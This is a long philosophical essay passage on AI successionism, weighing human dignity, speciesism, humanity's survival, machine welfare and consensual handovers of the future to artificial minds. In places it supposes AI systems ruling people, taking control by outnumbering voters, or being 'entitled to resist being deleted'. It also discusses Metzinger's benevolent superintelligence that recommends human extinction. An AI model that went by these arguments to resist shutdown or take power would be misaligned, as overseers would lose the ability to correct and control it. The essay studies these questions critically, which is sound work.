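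Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, sympathises with the claim that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong, since the harms to humans could be compensated or outweighed. Suppose that living beside post-persons added one in a million to each person's yearly chance of being sacrificed, but that their medical discoveries cut the yearly chance of dying from disease by one in a thousand. People would be much safer overall. Agar grants that humans might feel adequately compensated if the sacrifices were confined to rare emergencies, but he expects them to be much more common, because known differences in status greatly affect how we treat animals and things. Douglas had also suggested to Agar that the difference in status might be small enough to matter only in emergencies.

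Ingmar Persson objected that Agar was biased in favour of ordinary humans. According to Clarke and Savulescu, Persson thinks we have no duty to create post-persons, but that it would be good if we did, other things being equal. If morality permits post-persons to sacrifice us to save their own lives, he says, there can be no moral objection to their doing so. Clarke and Savulescu add that post-persons would probably reason better about morality and treat everyone better, humans included. Agar answered that justice, as Rawls understood it, gives priority to the worst off. Ordinary humans would be the worst off in a society that also included post-persons, so he concluded that we should avoid creating one.

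Persson's point counts only against blaming the post-persons. A person may have to accept a fair lottery for scarce medicine and still blame the official whose carelessness made the medicine scarce. Whether Agar is right to blame the creators depends on how large the losses would be and who would benefit. Douglas seems right that the answer could go either way. Clarke and Savulescu's hope for better moral reasoning is also uncertain for machines, since a mind can understand a moral argument without caring about it.

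Agar's argument poses a dilemma for successionists. If our protection does not depend on there being no beings above us, post-persons would have no right to sacrifice us. If it does, existing people have a strong reason not to create post-persons, whose existence would remove that protection. But this reason no longer applies once post-persons exist, and it does not settle how they should treat us.

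### What dignity leaves open

Respect for human dignity rules out killing existing people to make room for better minds, whatever the total benefit. It also rules out taking their food, or sterilising them by force so that their resources will pass to machines. It is therefore incompatible with any succession that goes ahead over people's objections and kills them.

Human dignity does not create a duty to keep the species going. If the five passengers reach land safely and decide never to have children, they violate nobody's dignity, since unconceived children have no claim to exist. The same is true if everyone makes that decision freely, as in Shiller's gradual extinction. Someone who thinks this would be a terrible loss needs a further reason, such as love of human life and its traditions. The religious tradition offers one in the biblical instruction to be fruitful, but the Church also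 honours celibate priests and nuns, so it doesn't think human dignity requires everyone to reproduce.

Dignity also does not require that humans remain in charge. The Vatican note cites the calling in Genesis to "till" and "keep" the earth, which may give a believer a reason not to hand that task to a machine. But this reason comes from a duty that God assigned to humans, not from the worth of each human being, which people would keep even if they lost that role.

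Dignity does limit how a superior mind may rule. In a 1793 essay, Kant wrote that a government that treats its subjects as a kind father treats his children is the greatest despotism imaginable, because it decides for adults how they are to be happy. By that standard, Vega could wrong people by ruling them for their own good, even if they ended up healthier and richer. It might instead hold office on terms that let people question its decisions and dismiss it. But if Vega is also a person, the same standard applies to humans who rule it, and they could not claim a permanent right to govern every artificial mind without asking what those minds would accept.

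## Preferring humanity because it is ours

Partiality might explain why anyone should want humanity to continue, which human dignity doesn't. A woman who rescues her brother from a fire before rescuing a stranger doesn't have to think her brother is worth more. Similarly, many people would side with humanity against its successors without believing that humans are cleverer, happier or nobler than machines.

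### The quarrel between Page and Musk

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument about AI between Elon Musk and Larry Page, then the head of Google, at Musk's birthday celebration in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

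There is good evidence that the two men quarrelled about this. Metz and colleagues, reporting for the New York Times, spoke to more than 80 people, including two guests at the party. The date is less certain. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, as Thier (2023) reports in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*. The friends may have argued more than once, or somebody may have misremembered the year.

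The harshest version comes from Musk alone. In April 2026, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Musk was recalling a private conversation from more than ten years earlier, and he had an interest in how the jury heard it. He told them that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, while OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk was suing out of "sour grapes", as reported by Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The jury rejected his suit in May, but the verdict doesn't establish whether he remembered Page's words correctly.

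Page also holds different views in the two versions. In one, he expects humans to merge with machines, a view similar to that of de Garis's Cyborgs. In the other, he wouldn't mind if every human died, which means accepting experiential succession in its most extreme form. It would be unfair to attribute the second view to Page on Musk's word alone.

Musk replied to the insult by expressing affection for humanity, and Fox Business took its headline from his reply: *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. He didn't claim that humans deserve the future or would make better use of it. The strength of his reply depends on whether affection for one's own kind can justify anything.

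### Two kinds of preference for humans

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975) by comparing speciesism to racism and sexism. The charge can apply to two different beliefs. Someone with an absolute preference for humanity believes that human interests matter more, so that any fair judge, even a machine, would put humans first. Someone with a relative preference believes only that humans have a reason to put humans first, just as machines would have a reason to put machines first.

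Suppose a captain gives members of her own kind three times the usual weight. If she is human, she will save one human rather than two artificial minds, since 3 is more than 2, but she will save four artificial minds rather than one human. An artificial captain with the same attitude would save one artificial mind rather than two humans. The artificial captain would be making a mistake if the preference for humans were absolute, but if it is relative, both captains are acting reasonably, and both give the other's kind some weight.

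Critics of speciesism often have in mind a stronger view, that humans have a unique moral status. Willert and Knudsen, in *Anthropocentrism in the Anthropocene*, distinguish several versions of this view. In one, only humans are moral patients, beings whose treatment matters morally. In another, only humans are moral agents, beings we can appropriately praise or blame. These beliefs are independent, since one can think that dogs matter without thinking that they have duties. Musk could reject both and still prefer humanity, because someone can care more about his own kind without holding either belief.

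Rescue cases don't show which preference people have, or even that they have one. Belshaw, in *What's Wrong with Anthropocentrism?*, observes that almost everyone would save a baby from a burning house before a kitten, and would still save humans first if they were friendless strangers of little use to society. He thinks humans "count in more ways", because they make plans and hope for things and so have more to lose, but he doesn't infer that they are superior. In his view, an animal's pain matters as much as ours, but its painless death is not bad for it at all.

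That last claim is doubtful, since a young dog that dies painlessly misses years of pleasure. But Belshaw's general approach explains why we save the baby without appealing to a bias towards our species, at least if we count the plans and hopes that the baby will come to have. Like Singer's graduated view, it could also rank a superintelligence above us, so a humanist who wants to prefer humans to machines needs a reason that doesn't depend on who has more to lose.

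### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The English philosopher Bernard Williams offered such a reason in "The Human Prejudice", an essay that appeared in 2006, three years after his death. His argument runs:

1. Things are important only to someone, from some point of view.
2. The universe has no point of view.
3. So it makes no sense to say that humans matter to the universe, or that they are too small to matter to it.
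4. Humans can judge what is important only from a human point of view.
5. From that point of view, the fact that someone is a human being is a reason to help him.

This is a good answer to anyone who says, as de Garis's Cosmists do, that human concerns are trivial on a cosmic scale. If the universe has no opinions, it can't consider our concerns trivial. The argument also counts against e/acc appeals to the "will of the universe".

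Williams thought that philosophers who want us to be perfectly impartial are trying to restore the cosmic point of view under another name. They imagine an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams doubted that anyone should want to see things that way. He suggested that if we really took in all that suffering, we would destroy the planet if we could. Nietzsche had warned that unlimited pity leads to a wish for extinction. A defender of impartiality can reply that an ideal observer would also take in all the joy, and that only someone overwhelmed by pain would forget it.

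The fifth step matters most for succession, and Williams tested it with a story. Benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive on Earth. They know our history well and conclude that our prejudices can't be reformed and that this part of the universe won't improve until they remove us. Williams thought that we wouldn't then owe the aliens any further argument, and that the only question left would be which side we were on.

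Singer answered him in *Speciesism and moral status*. He wrote that people hear the question "Which side are you on?" in wars and in ethnic and religious conflicts, usually from those who want to make any doubt look like treason. In his view, it divides the world into us and them and replaces the question of what is right. Singer thought it far-fetched that fair and well-informed judges could find no alternative to removing our species. But if they could find none, he said, we should be on the side that does what is right.

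Singer is correct that loyalty can't settle every question. A soldier who learns that his army is massacring prisoners should not decide what to do by asking which side he is on. Singer also has an answer to Williams's first step. A utilitarian doesn't need the universe to care about a pig's pain, because the pig cares, and a machine that could suffer would care too. If importance is always importance to someone, things are important to other beings as well as to humans.

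But Williams's story is a poor test of loyalty, because the aliens plan to remove people who want to live. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines a similar case, in which an alien fleet is on its way to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to win. Alexander appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property rather than to loyalty, and says that aliens who would violate those rights aren't as superior as they think. A neutral third species could side with us for the same reason.

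To see what loyalty contributes, we need a case in which nobody's rights are violated. Suppose the aliens harm nobody and only ask us to stop having children, so that they can settle the Earth after the last of us has died. Suppose too that they are right about how much better things would go. Many people would surely refuse, and they could do so without claiming that the aliens had threatened their rights. If they are entitled to refuse, it is because they are allowed to care more about a human future than about a better one.

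### Race, family and species

In "The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings: What Do We Owe the Gods?" (2009), Julian Savulescu compared the prejudice Williams defended to racial loyalty. If "she is human" is a good enough reason for humans to favour someone, then "she is white" might be a good enough reason for white people to do so, since each appeals to a group the speaker happens to belong to. Savulescu thinks what we owe to beings depends on what they are like, so godlike beings would have claims on us whatever their species.

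Williams had tried to block the comparison with racism. He thought that racists seldom offer a person's colour as their whole reason, and instead make false claims, such as that members of another race are lazy or stupid. "He's a human being" seems to need no such support. This is a fair description of how many racists have argued, but it doesn't solve the problem. A racist who dropped the false claims and said only that he preferred his own kind would be just as racist, though more honest.

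Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who opposes successionism, compares the preference for humanity with people's preference for their own families. Parents would refuse to exchange their daughter for a cleverer or happier girl. They don't have to show that she is the best child available, and nobody calls their refusal bigotry. The comparison is a good reply to the view that all partiality is irrational, but it leaves open whether a species is more like a family or a race.

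A shared life is the main justification for partiality in a family. Parents and children depend on each other, and have looked after and shaped each other. Two strangers don't have such a history merely because they are both white, or merely because they are both human. Two human strangers are still connected in some of the ways that Kittay describes, and either could have been adopted into the other's family.

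These connections are real, but they don't hold between all humans, and they could hold between a human and a machine. An artificial mind that had helped to raise a boy for fifteen years would share far more of his life than a fisherman on another continent. If a shared life justifies partiality, the boy has more reason to be partial to the machine. This should worry a humanist more than the comparison with racism does, because partiality is strongest towards those who are close to us, and the people most in need of protection are often close to nobody with power. An engineer who talks all day with a brilliant AI may come to feel closer to it than to an illiterate villager.

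A better way to tell loyalty to the species from racism is to look at what the loyalty is for. Alexander asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out his people would have been a racist, and says this would be a very strange use of the word. The Native American was defending his people's lives and land, while a colonist who appealed to racial loyalty was usually defending his power over others. Both were loyal to a group defined partly by descent, so the moral difference must lie in what they were prepared to do for it.

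By this standard, loyalty to humanity can be innocent or vicious. It is innocent when people resist being killed or driven out, though their rights already justify that. It also seems innocent when they decide what to create. A couple who choose to have a child rather than help build a happier machine don't wrong the machine, because it doesn't exist. But a father who may spend his savings on his daughter's piano lessons may not steal another child's medicine for her. Likewise, loyalty to humanity becomes vicious if we use it to excuse cruelty to conscious machines we have already built.

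### Morality and the human form of life

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and author of *The AI Mirror* (2024), offers a defense of humanity that relies less on affection. She thinks morality grows out of a form of life. Humans are social animals who are easily hurt and can't survive long alone, so they need trust, care, promises and forgiveness. In her view, there is no universal morality, independent of every form of life, that a machine could perceive more accurately than we can.

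If she is right, successionists can't assume that greater intelligence brings greater moral authority. A superintelligence may know much more than we do about physics, because physics is the same for both of us. But if it can't be lonely, doesn't age and has never had to rely on a neighbour, it might not understand any better than we do what neighbours owe each other.

The view has limits, because a practice can grow out of one way of living and still apply outside it. People probably developed arithmetic to keep track of goods and debts, but it also works for counting stars. Similarly, humans may have learned that cruelty is wrong by living with one another, and then recognised that cruelty to an animal is wrong for the same reason. Williams accepted something like this in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where he wrote that concern for other animals is a proper part of human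 life, though we can cultivate it only through our understanding of ourselves.

Future machines may also not be wholly outside our form of life. Current AI systems learn from human writing, and some work alongside people every day. Willert and Knudsen argue that anyone who demands an end to environmental destruction must be addressing humans, because nobody else could act on the demand. They call their position "ostensive humanism" because such a demand points to human beings. For now, the argument applies equally well to AI, since humans decide what to build. But if machines could also understand moral demands and act on them, people would have to address machines too, and humans would no longer be solely responsible for what happens.

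### A right to defend one's own place

Some opponents of succession are tired of being asked to justify humanity's existence. They claim a right to territory in a broad sense, which allows people to protect themselves, keep their part of the universe, and pursue goals simply because those goals are theirs. In their view, they and their descendants may go on living and holding power even if someone proves that a different arrangement would be better.

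This preference is partly right. A man may keep his garden without showing that he would make better use of it than his neighbour. If people had to earn their places again whenever a more deserving claimant appeared, they would never be secure, and the weakest would lose their places first. A right to stay protects the weakest because it doesn't depend on their abilities.

Critics have objected that the right to pursue one's own goals without justifying them permits too much. It would allow the founders of an AI company to pursue their goal of building superintelligence, and then allow the superintelligence to pursue its own goals and claim the whole universe as its territory. A principle meant to protect humans would then lead to whatever the strongest party wanted. These critics argue that the supposed right is only "might makes right", asserted by those who happen to be here first.

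The objection works against a right to pursue any goal, but not against a right to defend what one has, because that right limits everyone who holds it. If I may defend my garden, my neighbour may defend his, and neither of us may take the other's. An AI with the same right would perhaps be entitled to resist being deleted, but not to seize the Earth. The founders would also exceed their right if they built something that endangered everybody else's lives, just as a man may keep chemicals in his shed but not enough to blow up the street.

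The case is harder when nobody crosses a boundary. Imagine a fishing village where rich outsiders buy the houses one by one, always at a fair price. After thirty years, there are no fishermen left. Machines might similarly come to own most of the world through voluntary sales and contracts. A right to defend one's property doesn't prevent this, because the villagers sold theirs freely. They could have prevented it only by agreeing to limit what anyone could sell, and such limits need a justification that the sellers can accept.

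Critics also question who "we" are. One says he feels no more attachment to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of machines, because he expects neither to share his values. He cares about his own survival, not his lineage. Nobody can argue him into feeling that attachment, and the right to defend one's place doesn't require him to feel it. But that right doesn't entitle him to give away other people's places, including those of people who hope to have great-grandchildren.

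### Why humanity's survival matters to people now alive

Scheffler uses two thought experiments to support his claim that much of what we do would seem pointless if humanity were soon to end. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their full lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be horrified, partly because their friends and children would die in the collision. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but he thinks people would still lose heart.

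Scheffler concludes that, in one respect, the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. We know that everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and we manage to live with it, but we would find it much harder to live with the knowledge that nobody will come after us.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he gives four kinds of reason to care whether humanity continues, and it is worth asking of each whether artificial successors would do instead:

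- Our own interest gives us a reason, but successors could satisfy it only in part, since they would continue some of our projects and have no use for others.
- Love of humanity gives us another. Successors wouldn't satisfy it, any more than a delightful new neighbour makes up for the death of an old one.
- Valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Someone who values choral singing would need successors who sang, and wanted to.
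- Finally, there is a kind of reciprocity between generations, since future people will depend on what we do and the value of our activities depends on them. This could hold between us and successors who took up our work.

Scheffler's argument is a stronger case for human survival than against succession. How far successors could stand in for our descendants would depend on how much of human life they continued and on what people care about. By Scheffler's standards, someone who expected to be delighted by artificial heirs could lose little from succession, and most successionists say they would be delighted.

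Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) gives a reason that depends less on our feelings. Frick denies that we have a reason to create happy people just because they would be happy. He thinks human extinction would instead be a loss because humanity is valuable for its own sake, which gives us reason to preserve it. Similarly, we regret the disappearance of a language even if its last speakers lived well and their grandchildren are content to speak another. Frick's argument doesn't give us a reason to produce as many humans as possible, whereas a total utilitarian would have to care about the numbers.

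A successionist can ask what makes humanity valuable. If the answer is reason, art and love, then successors with more of these would have more of that value. G. A. Cohen offered humanists a reply in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He thought we have reason to cherish particular valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Suppose engineers could fell an old forest and plant a far richer one, with taller trees and more species. Many people would be glad to see the new forest grow on bare land but would still object to felling the old one.

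Cohen's attitude is common and seems reasonable, but it can't be absolute. He didn't think we should always preserve valuable things, and few people would keep an old hospital with lovely tiles if a new one would save thousands of lives. The attitude therefore gives us a reason against replacing humanity, but other reasons can outweigh it. It also applies to successors once they exist, since they too would be particular valuable things that no one should casually replace with something better.

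Elizabeth Finneron-Burns doubts that extinction would be wrong in itself. In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), she uses Scanlon's theory, on which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She examines four possible objections to letting humanity die out: it would prevent a great many happy lives, end the only intelligent life and civilisation we know of, cause pain and early deaths, and distress people who knew it was coming. She argues that only the last two can make an act wrong, because people who will never exist can't object to anything and the end of civilisation doesn't by itself wrong any particular person.

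On this account, Scheffler's reasons count only through their effects on people now alive, and Shiller's gradual extinction would wrong no one if nobody suffered or despaired over it. That may be correct, but it doesn't refute Frick, because Scanlon's theory concerns what we owe to each other, and something can be a terrible loss even if no one has broken a duty. If the last copy of a great poem crumbled in an attic nobody knew about, the world would lose something, though no one would be to blame. A humanist who accepts both arguments will think people have good reason to keep humanity going but do nothing wrong if they peacefully decline to take part.

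Opponents of AI can therefore respond to Matthew Barnett's charge that they secretly prefer their own species by admitting the preference without embarrassment and explaining it. Though this relative preference gives humans a reason to want a human future, it doesn't give a neutral judge one, and it can't show that the successors would be wrong to prefer themselves.

### What people say when asked

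Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested some of these attitudes in "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019). Their experiments, with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, adapted a question of Derek Parfit's. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who thinks that extinction is uniquely bad will choose the difference between the second and third, because only the third outcome leaves nobody to recover.

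In one American sample, the share who chose it depended heavily on how the researchers described the case:

| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills humans | 23% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 39% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% |
| Catastrophe makes humans infertile and kills nobody | 47% |
| Survivors would go on to build a utopia | 77% |

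Most people seem to focus on the deaths when they hear about a catastrophe that kills humans. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, more of them notice the loss of the species. This gives Frick and Scheffler some support, since people do show concern for humanity as a whole when no immediate horror distracts them. But the largest change came from promising a wonderful future, which suggests that people care about what humanity's survival would lead to. The researchers didn't ask whether a wonderful future for machines would do just as well, so successionists and their opponents can both draw support from the result.

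In "Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do" (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues asked 622 people, both adults and children aged five to nine, whom to save when different numbers of humans and of dogs or pigs were in danger. Most adults chose one human even over a hundred dogs. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as highly as a person's. Most children saved ten pigs rather than one person. The researchers concluded that people probably learn from their society to rank humans so far above animals.

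The study doesn't show that the adults are wrong. Children also learn late, and from other people, that they should keep promises to people they dislike. Five-year-olds may also understand dogs better than they understand what an adult loses by dying. But the study undermines the claim that putting humans first is an instinct so deep that nobody could seriously question it. If children acquire the preference from their surroundings, children who grew up with friendly, talkative machines might acquire a different one.

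"Humans First" (2022), by Caviola and colleagues, is the study closest to the dispute between Williams and Singer. In six experiments with 2,217 participants, most people put humans before animals even when the researchers described the animals as having equal or greater mental capacities. Many also thought that members of every species should put their own kind first, a relative preference, while others seemed to think that humans have greater value in an absolute sense.

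The popularity of a preference doesn't settle whether it is justified. Large majorities have approved of slavery, and one would expect evolution to produce a preference for one's own group whether or not it was justified. Answers that shift from 23% to 77% depending on how the case is described are also a poor basis for a theory. But Scheffler's argument is partly a claim about what people value, so evidence about their values bears on it directly. If surveys found that most people would feel no loss at being the last humans, so long as machines carried on, he would have to give up much of his case.

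Recent polls haven't asked that question clearly. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, about two-thirds wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI until they could show it was safe and controllable, or never to build it. A respondent might have given that answer out of love for humanity, fear of dying, or distrust of the companies. Even Faggella might have agreed that developers should wait.

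## Whether a humanist could accept succession

Concern for the vulnerable might count in favour of succession as well as against it. The machines might be the vulnerable ones, though humanists usually assume that humans need protection from them. Human life might contain so much suffering that a compassionate mind would want it to end, or people might choose artificial heirs without harming anyone. If any of these arguments succeeds, a humanist can consistently accept at least one kind of succession, and the conflict claim is false.

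### Machines as the weaker party

A very capable being can still be at someone else's mercy. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus began life as a slave in the Roman Empire, and his intelligence did not protect him from his owner. A conscious AI could be even worse off, since its owner could copy it, rewrite its desires or delete it. A humanist who thinks less able people are still owed protection can hardly deny it to such a machine for being more able.

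Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 conference session at which Sutton objected to enslaving AIs and suggested that we might regard some of them as citizens rather than tools. He didn't want every system to be free, and gave self-driving vehicles as an exception. He also thought that humans and AIs could live together without sharing all their goals, as people already do.

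If such AIs were conscious, a humanist should agree with most of this. But the fact that slavery is wrong doesn't support Sutton's further view that we should not resist succession. Abolitionists demanded that slaveholders free their slaves, not that they give up their own votes or stop having children.

Citizenship for AIs could still lead to control succession by a fair vote, because AIs that copied themselves quickly would soon outnumber human voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting the copying. A humanist could also propose a constitution under which neither humans nor AIs can overrule the other group on vital matters. Belgium, for example, passes certain laws only with a majority among both its Dutch-speaking and its French-speaking members of parliament.

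A larger worry is that lasting human control could cause suffering on an enormous scale. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger counts suffering in "negative self-model moments", meaning any moment in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. In Metzinger (2017), *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, he warns that copying could multiply such moments dramatically. If a company ran a million copies of one mind for a year, and each spent 1% of the time in distress, together they would experience 10,000 years of distress. The owners would profit from the copies' work and could easily persuade themselves that machines feel nothing. Few people doubt that farm animals can feel pain, and the way people treat them suggests that the copies might be treated badly too.

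However, it doesn't follow that we should hand power to AIs. Metzinger argues for a moratorium on trying to create artificial consciousness, or even risking it. Without conscious machines, there would be no machine suffering and no experiential succession. If such machines already existed, a humanist would have to demand protection for them, but rule by AIs might not provide it. A superintelligence might use billions of lesser minds as workers, and it wouldn't treat them kindly just because it was artificial too.

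AI researchers have often asked Metzinger why nobody could build a self-conscious machine that reliably doesn't suffer. He thinks this is a good question and that governments should fund research on it. Such a machine would remove his main reason against creating conscious successors, but it would also remove the argument that we must give up control to spare them suffering.

### A kind machine that recommends extinction

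Metzinger's essay is mainly about a case in which compassion favours the end of human life itself. He imagines a superintelligence that surpasses us in ethics as well as science, and that we know to be better at both. It is benevolent and respects our values, so its makers haven't given it the wrong goals by accident. It reasons roughly as follows:

1. Conscious creatures on Earth suffer, and fail to get what they want, far more often than they themselves could ever discover.
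2. Suffering is not simply the opposite of happiness. It demands immediate change, and the sufferer feels that he is losing control of himself. Humans dimly recognise this when they think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier.
3. So, by humans' own values, preventing suffering matters more than producing joy.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. So it would be best for all future self-conscious beings on this planet never to exist.

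The machine also works out that humans can't accept this because they have evolved an "existence bias", which drives them to sacrifice almost anything to prolong their lives, whether or not living is good for them.

Metzinger claims only that a machine could conceivably arrive at anti-natalism, the view that it is bad to bring people into existence, for purely altruistic reasons. He doesn't predict that any of this will happen or estimate how likely it is. He thinks the machine would be making our existing values consistent rather than discovering a moral fact, because he doesn't believe there are moral facts. He also says that the first premise might be false, or that we might make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to our brains, perhaps with the machine's help. He calls this happier possibility "Scenario 2", but points out that wild animals would go on suffering even if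 every human became a "vegan Buddha". He does assert as his own view that existence bias is our deepest cognitive bias.

Whether the machine's compassion is compatible with humanism depends on how the machine acts on it. Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children. According to *Better never to kill?*, most of them, including the philosopher David Benatar, abhor the idea of ending existing lives to prevent suffering. A machine would respect people's standing if it merely advised them to stop having children, but not if it secretly sterilised them for their own good. People who agreed with the advice could follow it without wronging anybody. Metzinger expects humans to immediately declare war on an anti-natalist superintelligence, which suggests that few would take its advice.

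The advice might also be wrong. Weaker people have often disagreed with outsiders who judged that their lives were not worth living. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported in 1999 that just over half of their interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. The superintelligence could reply that existence bias had distorted these answers. But it must have used people's reports and behaviour to learn which brain states are painful. If it trusts reports of misery but dismisses reports of contentment, it needs to explain why.

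In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor agrees with Metzinger that there are many reasons to prioritise reducing suffering, and he thinks the idea of existence bias has merit. But he doubts that there is one correct way to teach a machine ethics. If its makers tell it to infer our values from our choices, it will never conclude that we are biased towards living, because we choose to live. If they tell it to work out what better-informed versions of us would want, it will have to resolve our inconsistencies, which it can do in many ways. The machine's verdict would therefore depend partly on how its makers chose to instruct it, and people who found the verdict monstrous could reasonably suspect a fault in the instructions rather than a bias of their own.

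Gloor also objects to judging a life only by how it feels. A woman may endure years of pain to finish a book or raise a son, and think her life worth having because of what she did with it. For the future after advanced AI, he wants a plan with the broadest possible support, comparatively little suffering and safeguards against catastrophe. He thinks the need for broad support most probably rules out universal anti-natalism but allows Scenario 2.

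Even if the machine were right about everything, its argument would not favour artificial heirs. Someone who wants above all to prevent suffering should welcome new minds only if they don't suffer, and would be just as satisfied with an empty planet. Metzinger says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence if it saw good reason to. His scenario illustrates Nietzsche's warning that pity leads to extinction, and the machines could die out too.

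### A succession without victims

Suppose humanity consists of 10,000 people on one island. They share it with artificial minds that they know to be conscious and happy. Over several decades, every adult freely decides to raise artificial children instead of having human ones. The islanders set aside enough farmland and housing for a new human generation in case anyone changes their mind. Their artificial children love them and look after them in old age, and the last human dies at 95 among friends.

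A humanist might find this very sad. He might have tried to talk the islanders out of it, since humanity is valuable and many of us love it. But every islander's welfare and standing counted fully, so he can't say that anyone was wronged. A humanist can therefore accept at least one succession, though a very unlikely one, and the conflict claim is false as a general thesis. More realistic successions would lack some of the island's advantages, and some of these advantages matter more than others.

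**Most people might consent to succession while some refuse.** Suppose 9,900 islanders want artificial heirs and 100 want human grandchildren. If the 100 are free to have them and their number doubles every 30 years, there will be 10,000 humans again in about 200 years. The majority can prevent this only by forbidding the others to have children. A humanist must object, because being outvoted doesn't reduce a person's moral standing. Sutton told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants, because this brings people who want different futures into conflict. He was cautioning people who want humans to keep control, but his remark applies equally to a majority that imposes artificial heirs on everyone.

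Control succession needs less agreement if people can reverse it. Citizens who voted against a government still have to obey its laws, so a majority might put AIs in charge of the island's courts for ten years. A permanent handover is different even if everyone votes for it, because people born later would have to live under a ruler they never chose. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine called binding later generations in this way "governing beyond the grave". Islanders who choose to have no human children at least avoid this problem, because they have no human descendants to bind.

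**Pressure on those who refuse.** Suppose nobody forbids the 100 to have children, but refusing puts them at a disadvantage. Some disadvantages are nobody's fault. A human child on the island will have few human playmates, and the other islanders have no duty to provide more. But if the island closes its maternity ward and pays family allowances only for artificial children, rich couples can still have human children and poor couples can't. A humanist must object here too, because the poor are giving up human children to eat, and their welfare counts as much as anyone's. One way to judge whether people have really consented is to ask whether they would make the same choice if refusing didn't deprive them of anything essential.

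People who hope to become the successors by uploading their minds face a similar problem. In The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres asks who would own the computers running digital minds and who could join. Torres predicts that technology billionaires would keep everyone else out, citing their gated communities and bunkers. That is a guess, but ownership would matter even if everyone could join, because a person whose mind ran on a company's computer might die if he missed a payment.

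**Neglect of the last generation.** Seventy years after the last human birth, every islander is at least 70. No younger humans are left to nurse them or grow their food, so they depend completely on their artificial heirs. If the heirs lose interest and let them go hungry, a humanist must object, because people don't lose their claim to care when they become less useful. But by then, objecting may achieve nothing. The islanders would need to secure their care decades earlier, while they could still change their plans, and a promise from the heirs may not be enough.

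**Doubt about whether the heirs are conscious.** Suppose the islanders think there is only an even chance that their heirs feel anything. For Shiller or Faggella, this is the most important change, because the whole value of the future depends on whether the heirs are conscious. A humanist may also think the islanders reckless. But if they know the odds and still choose artificial heirs, they don't wrong one another, even if the heirs turn out to feel nothing. A humanist must object only if somebody deceived the islanders, for instance if the company that built the heirs hid its own doubts. People can't properly consent to something they have been misled about.

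Finally, suppose the islanders sign all their farmland over to the heirs for ever. Ten years later, some younger people want children but have no land to feed them. Adults may make irrevocable choices about their own lives, so the people who signed have no grounds for complaint. But a girl who was five at the time signed nothing, and a humanist must object on her behalf because the adults took away a choice that should have been hers. No succession that ends in human extinction can stay reversible for ever, but people can keep it possible to have human children for as long as any human might want them.

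### Samuel's new humanism

Sigal Samuel argues in Vox that we need a new humanism before the AI successionists win. Her version doesn't prescribe what a human being must be, and it doesn't rank species. She holds that people may choose to coexist with new kinds of mind but don't owe it to evolution or the universe to do so.

A humanist without a fixed blueprint for humanity can't object to people adding machinery to their brains merely because the result looks unnatural, but he can object if they use their new abilities to dominate their neighbours. Refusing to rank species answers the charge of speciesism, because the humanist doesn't claim that humans are superior. On the same view, superintelligences have no right to claim superiority either. Samuel's position is still compatible with a relative preference for humanity.

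Samuel's idea that coexistence is a choice works best before the new minds exist. People may decline to create conscious machines, but if they create them, they can't simply get rid of them. And if one company builds a new kind of mind, eight billion people will have to live with it, most without having chosen to. Her humanism therefore seems to require that the public have a say before anyone builds such minds, not just that each person be free to decide whether to use them.

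### Living beside a much stronger party

Truthdig reports that Sam Altman said in 2016 that unless humans and AIs merged, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". The Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas was more hopeful at the session with Sutton. Rifat quotes him as saying that there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton replied that he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance.

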